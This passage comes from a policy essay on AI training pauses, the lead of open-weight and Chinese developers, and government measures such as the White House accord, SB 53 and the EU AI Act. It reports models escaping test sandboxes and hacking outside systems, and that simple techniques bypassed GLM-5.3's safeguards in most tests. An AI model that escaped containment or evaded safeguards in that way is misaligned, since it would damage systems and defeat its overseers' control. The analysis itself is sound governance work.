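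OpenAI named its embedded assessors in November, too late for them to observe either of its pauses from inside. Anthropic's delay was easier to check because METR's evaluators had been on site since October, which put them in a good position to learn whether pre-training had started. However, the public account of the delay is Amodei's.

The late announcements are nearly as great a problem as the lack of verification. A pause can encourage rivals to stop only if they know about it while it is happening. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause after most of the training had resumed. A company may understandably want to keep a security flaw secret until it is fixed, but the delay meant that neither pause could have started a joint one.

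Rivals' releases are also weak evidence of whether they gained from the pauses. A model released in September has usually finished most of its training well before then, so a few lost weeks of training may not affect a company's releases until months later. The companies that paused also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched Astra soon after its August pause, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November, the same month it put off pre-training its next model.

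### How much the pauses prove

The pauses deserve to be taken seriously because they were expensive and nobody ordered them. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On the weekend that news of its September pause broke, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not following White House orders. Neither company waited for a promise from its rivals before it paused. In the simple games described earlier, a company that pauses alone gets the worst payoff, but these pauses suggest that pausing alone for a few weeks is not as bad as those games assume.

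Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic either. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced the delay, although they had fallen below their offer price the week before. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning, but this rise does not support the fear that investors will punish a listed company for any delay.

The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. A model that escapes its sandbox can damage its developer's own systems. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Because carrying on as usual after the Hugging Face incident would also have hurt OpenAI, its pauses are weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice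 without outside scrutiny.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence on that point because no incident prompted it. It is still one decision, by a company under pressure from its staff and politicians to show that it could slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. A rival would therefore find it hard to predict the company's next decision.

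All of the pauses were also short. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to at most 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is six weeks so far. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The longest pause is about an eighth of a year and covers only one stage of training at one company.

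In 2026 the companies paused to do work they already knew how to do, such as closing network gaps, extending monitors and repairing training tasks, and they could expect to finish within weeks. A company that stopped because nobody knew how to align its next model couldn't predict when it could resume. None of the 2026 pauses tested whether a company in that position would keep choosing to wait while its lead disappeared.

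Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The 2026 pauses were mostly neither predictable nor verifiable. A competitor could reasonably have expected OpenAI or Anthropic to stop for a few weeks after the next serious escape, which is more than it could have expected in 2025. But it could not have known which work would stop or when that work would resume.

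Amodei also wrote in the September essay that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, without letting projects there pull ahead. On that view, even a pause that every leading American company joined could last no longer than that lead.

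## Capability gaps: developers outside the pledges

Amodei argues that a pause can last only as long as the lead over developers who carry on. If so, its length depends on who hasn't promised to stop and how far behind they are. The closest are mostly Chinese, and many of them publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify the models, and nobody can take them back.

### Developers without a pause commitment

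None of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025 was Chinese. The most capable open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from Moonshot, a Chinese company that hasn't signed the Seoul commitments either. The French developer Mistral signed them, according to MLex (2025), but is not on METR's list.

A company can publish its models' weights and still have a framework. Amazon makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and its framework sets conditions for withholding a release but not for halting training.

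Outsiders know little about how Chinese developers test their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the 857 were presumably too weak to need a report. But a rival deciding whether to pause can't take private tests into account.

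### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China, was the only Chinese frontier company among the first signatories of the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a substantial limitation. MiniMax and others had joined by February 2025. These companies formally accepted the same duty to stop as OpenAI and Anthropic, but in 2025 the Chinese signatories still hadn't published the frameworks they had promised, so nobody could tell when that duty would apply.

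More Chinese companies have signed a domestic document, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Its first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business. The sixth commitment is to research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and to share the findings. That is a promise to study loss of control, which a company can keep without ever halting a training run. When companies restated the commitments in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

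The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further that year. With the consultancy Concordia AI, it published a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development, deployment or both when a model is in the red zone. This is a real if-then rule, but the laboratory isn't one of the companies closest to the frontier.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its four areas of concern. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and has a procedure for approving releases. This is a significant change, since METR's count of published frameworks a year earlier included none from DeepSeek. But the procedure covers the release of finished models, so rivals can't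 treat it as a promise to stop training.

The Chinese government has also published guidance through TC260, its national committee on cybersecurity standards. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether its development will outrun human control. It also makes promoting innovation the first priority. Companies may take such guidance seriously because the government issued it, but that would be evidence of the state's influence rather than evidence that voluntary pledges work.

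### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

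The delay did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to publicise this, but other testers had found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive cyber or hazardous biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

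Some safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening and monitoring, and can often undo the training. Open weights make Karnofsky's two conditions (a safe release and secure weights) nearly impossible to meet, and the only dependable safeguard is not to publish the weights.

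### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public models. The calculation uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

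On this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. Kimi was two months behind at its release and three months behind 29 days later, even though it hadn't become any worse.

For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months, which Barry reported in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI combines the results of many cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

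The two figures differ partly because they describe different models at different points in the release cycle. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 in mid-October, and Z.ai had planned to publish its weights at the end of August. Counted back from the end of August, as in Raschka's figure of 64 days, the cyber gap was only four to five months.

Estimates of how far open models lag also measure different abilities, but the lag isn't always largest in hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched a model from the previous December overall and one from February in cyber capabilities, at least approximately. On that evidence, it was about six months behind in general and four in hacking.

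The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but the result suggests that open models have more trouble sustaining a long attack than carrying out its parts.

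Public tests may overstate the capabilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the test data was public, but by eight to ten months where it was private. One possible reason is that developers train on the public questions, deliberately or not.

Most of the broader estimates of the gap for 2026 are close to four months. In May, Epoch AI found an average of about four months for general capability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these comparisons use public models, but a pause on training would affect unreleased ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leading companies hold back their best models for longer than their followers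 do, their real lead is larger than these figures.

### An illustration of a partial pause

Suppose the leading companies are *g* months ahead and pause training for *T* months while their followers continue. Each month, the followers make *s* months of progress, measured at the leaders' normal pace. When the pause ends, the leaders' lead is *g* − *sT* months. The numbers below are illustrative, with gaps taken from the measurements above and speeds chosen for simplicity.

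| Followers' position and speed | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind, full speed (*s* = 1) | Level | Followers 3 months ahead |
| 3 months behind, half speed (*s* = 0.5) | Leaders 1.5 months ahead | Level |
| 6.5 months behind, full speed | Leaders 3.5 months ahead | Leaders 0.5 months ahead |
| 6.5 months behind, half speed | Leaders 5 months ahead | Leaders 3.5 months ahead |

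The longest pause the leaders can take without being overtaken is *g*/*s*, where *g* is their lead and *s* is the followers' speed as a fraction of their full speed. A three-month lead would cover Anthropic's six-week delay even if the followers kept their full speed. It would cover the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted only if the followers slowed to a quarter of their speed for a one-year pause, or an eighth for a two-year pause.

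Followers might slow down if the leaders stopped releasing models, because they would have less to copy. They can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and avoid failed experiments by copying what has already worked. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at this work, having built models of this type for longer than almost anyone. A company like that would probably slow down less.

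Assuming that the followers drop to half speed on the first day also favors the leaders. On that day the followers are still three months behind and can learn from models the leaders have already released. If they slowed to half speed only when they had nobody left to copy, they would catch up after three months and be a month and a half ahead after six. In 2026, the companies that paused training also kept releasing finished models, which gave their followers more to learn from.

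### Who gains from a partial pause

One objection to a pause by a few companies is that it hands the lead to the least careful developers. Z.ai's weak safeguards make this a serious worry. If an open-weight developer took the lead, anyone could run the most capable model without monitoring. AISI values the current gap between closed and open models because cyber defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders would not have that time to prepare if an ability appeared first in an open model.

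"Least careful" is too harsh a label for every developer outside the pledges, since Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and DeepSeek now has a policy. But a partial pause fails if any company continues development, even one that isn't reckless.

Supporters of a narrow pause can reply that a few companies hold most of the resources needed to advance the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the leaders with about a seventh as much computing power, which could mean that they don't need much. It could also mean that they need little only while they are following, because finding out what works by experiment takes far more computing power than repeating a known result. If so, *s* would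 fall just as the followers caught up, and the leaders could safely pause for somewhat longer than the table suggests.

This reply works better for some dangers than others. An open model can already turn security fixes into attacks. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A pause by companies in San Francisco would not affect that model. But recursive self-improvement would probably appear first at the companies with the best models and the most computing power, so stopping those few companies would delay it for a while.

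All of the leading developers would have to stop, however, and they are closer to each other than to their followers. In October, Google's best model scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, against 169 for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI had equated eight points with about four months, so three points is roughly six weeks. If Anthropic and OpenAI had paused then and Google had continued at its usual pace, Google could have taken the lead well before Moonshot or Z.ai. Anthropic extended its lead in November with a model that scored 174. Google DeepMind's framework includes a condition for halting training, but it depends only on whether the company judges its security adequate.

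For a pause of up to about three months, the reply seems stronger than the objection if all the leading companies join. For a longer pause, the outcome depends on how fast the other developers would progress with no new work from the leaders to build on. Nobody has measured that, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough.

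## The political record: what pledges cost and what governments add

Even a pause of a few months needs all the leading developers to join. Supporters of pledges argue that a promise is the easiest way to get them to do so, because people can sign one without agreeing about the danger and no legislature has to vote. Events in Washington in September 2026 came close to testing that argument.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the danger

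In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether dangerous capabilities are coming can still agree on what to do if they arrive. Suppose two executives are deciding whether their company should promise to pause if a model reaches a weapons threshold. A pause would cost the company $10 billion. One executive thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a model reaching the threshold within three years, so she expects the promise to cost $500 million. The other puts the chance at 80 percent and expects it to cost $8 billion, but he also thinks the company would badly need the pause. Both could sign the promise even though they would not agree to stop today.

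The first executive signs because she doesn't expect to pay. Once tests suggest that the threshold is near, her expected cost climbs towards $10 billion, giving her a strong reason to dispute the tests or rewrite the promise. Anthropic promised to pause when its thresholds looked distant, and withdrew the promise as they came closer.

A law faces political opposition from the start. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a frontier model completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several AI companies opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither provision.

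Promises can also spread without legislation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff pushes companies to copy one another's safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread better testing or a published framework, but it is less likely to spread a pause, which could drive away some of the researchers a company wants to hire. Amodei also acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field.

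### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of the industry at the White House, where he and six of them signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

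Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the rest. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
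2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

None of these layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model. The accord also sets no capability threshold, so it isn't an if-then commitment. The nearest thing to a stop is the promise to fix problems. A company might have to interrupt a training run to do that, but it would decide that itself.

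Five of the six companies had promised more in Seoul two years earlier, when they agreed not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain. The accord improves on Seoul in one way, because its signatories promised to let an independent assessor examine their controls. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, since an outside auditor may have far less access than an employee.

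Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In terms of the games described earlier, the auditors could raise the chance that someone notices a breach (*d*), but the only penalty would still be damage to the company's reputation (*F*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, although antitrust law may keep them from using those meetings to arrange a joint pause.

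The second layer depends on managers acting on the problems that internal teams find. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Supporters and critics of the accord mostly agree that it is incomplete. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and credited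 the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The bill that failed the same day

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request, and according to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

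One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill, but a broader effort was failing too. Senators from both parties had been negotiating an AI safety bill in the Commerce Committee. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce one before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

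The claim that pledges are politically easy to make therefore held up well. A president who opposed regulation signed one, as did executives who had publicly quarrelled over whether to slow down, while Congress couldn't agree on a bill. But the accord was easy to sign partly because signers didn't have to promise to stop. Karnofsky's argument was about promises that would require a major sacrifice if the danger appeared, and the White House did not test how many companies would sign one of those.

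### The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation

Critics worry that a modest pledge can prevent a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled when companies can prevent regulation by cutting pollution voluntarily. The companies first decide how much to cut. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising, and a political contest over regulation follows only if they do. The companies can avoid that contest by cutting just enough pollution that organising is no longer worthwhile.

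In a simplified version with invented numbers, a safety law is worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it costs 4. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth *v*, a successful campaign gains the public 10 − *v*. Once *v* reaches 6, that gain no longer exceeds the cost, so nobody campaigns.

This needn't be bad for the public, which ends up with 6, the same as if it had paid for the campaign and won the law. The companies avoid the cost of stricter rules and of lobbying against them. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which this kind of self-regulation makes both sides better off.

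The result changes if the campaign might fail. If it has a chance *q* of success, its expected gain is *q*(10 − *v*), and companies can prevent it by providing 10 − 4/*q*:

| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Voluntary safety needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 |
| 75 percent | 4.7 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 40 percent or less | 0 |

The weaker the threat of a law, the less companies have to promise. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence that the threat matters. Using US data on toxic chemical releases, they found that companies cut their emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they treated as a measure of the threat of regulation.

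The theory is less reassuring for AI than for pollution, partly because it assumes the public can tell what voluntary measures are worth. If people believe a pledge is worth 6 when it is worth 2, they still won't campaign, and they lose 4. That mistake is easier to make about an AI company's safeguards than about a chemical plant's reported emissions. A voluntary measure may also fail to replace the most important part of a law. A chemical company can remove half of its pollution by itself, but if a developer pauses by itself and its rivals reach the same capability a few weeks later, it has not achieved half of what a stop would.

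### Have pledges prevented AI laws?

The order of events in September makes it unlikely that the accord defeated federal legislation, because the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed it. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was elusive. Opposition to regulation probably explains both why Washington chose a voluntary accord and why it had no law.

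The theory would also predict this. Because a law was unlikely, companies could satisfy the White House without promising much. The accord may still have made a later law less likely, since politicians who oppose one can now cite it. Duball called it a stopgap for federal legislation, and the signatories wrote only that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the stopgap has become permanent.

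The earlier history counts somewhat against the critics. Three months after the first companies made their 2023 White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the cause was the change of president, not the companies' pledges. California then based SB 53 largely on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. This supports Karnofsky's view of pledges as a trial run for regulation.

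California's record also suggests a milder version of the critics' worry, that pledges may limit what laws require without preventing them. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, which the leading companies had already agreed to do, but leaves out the shutdown capability in SB 1047, which they had not accepted. Legislators may find it easier to adopt what an industry already does than to go further. California alone isn't enough evidence to tell, because the governor's veto of SB 1047 would have pushed legislators towards a weaker bill even if no company had published a framework.

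### A legal duty to keep one's own promises

Governments can back a stop to different degrees, and each kind of backing helps with different parts of it. The table compares four kinds on the five tasks of a credible stop.

| Backing | Detect the danger | Decide to halt | Carry it out | Cover rivals | Make it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: a pledge | Company | Company | Company | Signatories only | Until the company changes its mind |
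| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Company, with some reports to the state | Company, under its own rules | Company, at risk of a fine | Large developers within the state's reach | Until the company publishes a new framework |
| Power to block a release | Company and regulator | Regulator | Company, under a legal order | Everyone selling in that market | Until the regulator is satisfied |
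| International agreement with inspection | Company and inspectors | The agreement's terms or its governing body | Governments | Every country that joins | While the agreement holds |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

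SB 53's ban on false statements may be the most useful of these provisions for a stop. A company that announced a pause and secretly kept training could face a legal penalty as well as embarrassment. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to promise a pause, and a company that has promised one can drop the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's requirement that companies follow their frameworks may discourage strong promises, because California can fine a company for breaking a promise to pause but not for leaving it out. Lawyers at any company would notice this difference. Anthropic withdrew its own promise eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law was one of them.

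New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's own framework said. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the act close to SB 53. The act does require developers to report incidents faster than SB 53 does, within 72 hours.

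The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

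On paper, the EU's AI code of practice provides the strongest legal support for a promise to halt training. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to justify the decision to a regulator, the European Commission. The AI Act is binding whether or not a company signs the code, but a company that ignored the code would lose its easiest way of proving that it obeyed the Act.

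The penalties differ enormously:

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 11 minutes' revenue |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 11 minutes' revenue, then 32 |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue |

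Even the European fine might not deter a company that expected a few weeks' lead to be worth more than eleven days' revenue. It could still sway an undecided company, which the American fines almost certainly wouldn't.

There has been little time for enforcement. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. In the United States, the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, which OpenAI denies, and California is suing OpenAI over the safeguards on its models. Duball also describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, brought by a law firm and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They allege that the intrusion broke a California law against computer fraud, and argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

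Lawsuits over damage can make carelessness more expensive even without a new safety law. But a court usually acts after the damage is done, and compensation would mean little after a catastrophe on the scale these companies' thresholds describe. The threat of liability could help bring about an earlier stop if it made a company's board or insurers more cautious.

### Power to block a release

A regulator that can block a release takes the decision away from the company that would profit from it. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider would have to comply even if its own framework contained a competitor clause.

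The power covers only the European market. A company could keep a blocked model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, or use it privately in the United States to build a successor. Blocking a release works best against dangers that arise when customers use a model, such as weapons advice, and does much less about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company before release.

American senators considered a similar power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and allowed the federal government to block unsafe models. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the committee's talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The talks stalled two weeks later.

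The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as would a national policy framework that the White House (2026) has proposed to Congress. Replacing SB 53 with a federal power to block models could help bring about a stop, since SB 53 doesn't let California block anything. But this would help only if the federal government were willing to use the power. Otherwise, the country would lose a weak duty that states were enforcing, with no enforced federal duty to replace it.

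*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. This would extend duties like those in SB 53 to the whole country, but would not by itself create a duty to stop.

The federal government instead has a voluntary review, which Trump set up by executive order at the start of June 2026. Developers can submit frontier models to the government before release. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the review would work, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objected that only a handful of large companies would learn the standards, because the White House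 planned to publish neither the framework nor its evaluation criteria.

The review can help with detection, since government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company doesn't. It is reasonable to keep some of those tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But a company that dislikes the result has no legal duty to hold the model back. And if other developers don't know what counts as failing, they can't tell whether a rival's model passed comfortably, passed narrowly or failed.

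### What developers ask governments to do

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government for help. It had 1,171 signatories at one count and 1,386 at a later one. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

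The statement's signatories asked for the ability to slow frontier AI development deliberately, not for a pause. Building that ability, like building MIRI's off switch, would not commit anyone to using it. This probably made the statement easier to sign, for the same reason that a conditional promise is easier to make. It may also explain why the chief scientists of competing companies signed it.

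The statement is good evidence about whether pledges can substitute for state power, because its signatories know the pressures inside these companies better than outsiders do. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His claim was too strong for halts of a few weeks, as the pauses later that year show. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more hopeful about voluntary action and wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. But he saw this as a beginning, and also signed the request for government support.

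By November, Amodei had gone further and proposed a US law that would make developers assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow frontier development as a whole. The assessments, audits and evaluators would help detect danger and check what a company was doing. The limits on speed would take the decision to slow down away from the company and apply to its American rivals as well.

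Amodei's most specific recommendation is a limit on self-improvement, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though the company may lengthen it. The difference of at least 46 days roughly indicates how much longer a company's leader thinks the company can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

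A fixed wait would be easier to enforce than a capability threshold. An inspector would need to know when the company finished training the model and when its researchers started using it, but would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous. The company could falsely claim that training wasn't finished or that a new model didn't advance the frontier, so the law would have to define when training ends, what counts as advancing the frontier, and which uses count as AI research. These definitions are difficult, but lawyers and engineers could probably settle them sooner than scientists could agree on whether a model is safe.

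Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture applies to these requests too, since large companies can more easily afford the auditors and evaluators that such rules require. A uniform wait is less open to that charge because it would hold back the leading companies the most, as they are the ones with new frontier models to delay.

### Agreements between countries

A US law would bind the companies that are furthest ahead, but not their Chinese followers. Amodei's September plan therefore included both coordination with China on AI safety and continued limits on exporting advanced chips to it. The two governments have taken one small step. Amodei notes that during a state visit in September, the White House established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned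 down calls for further cooperation.

A hotline lets one government tell another about an escaped model, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't let either check whether the other's companies have stopped training. That would take inspection, and Trump is doubtful about inspecting AI companies even at home. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after signing the accord, according to Duball. His doubt is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders inspecting models. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

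Other countries have mostly issued declarations. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), issued in November, affirmed a common responsibility to build AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all", and described the adoption of reliable AI as an unprecedented driver of progress. Governments can agree on such goals for the same reason that companies can agree on the White House accord, but the goals alone don't specify when AI development should stop.

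*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Burnham warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

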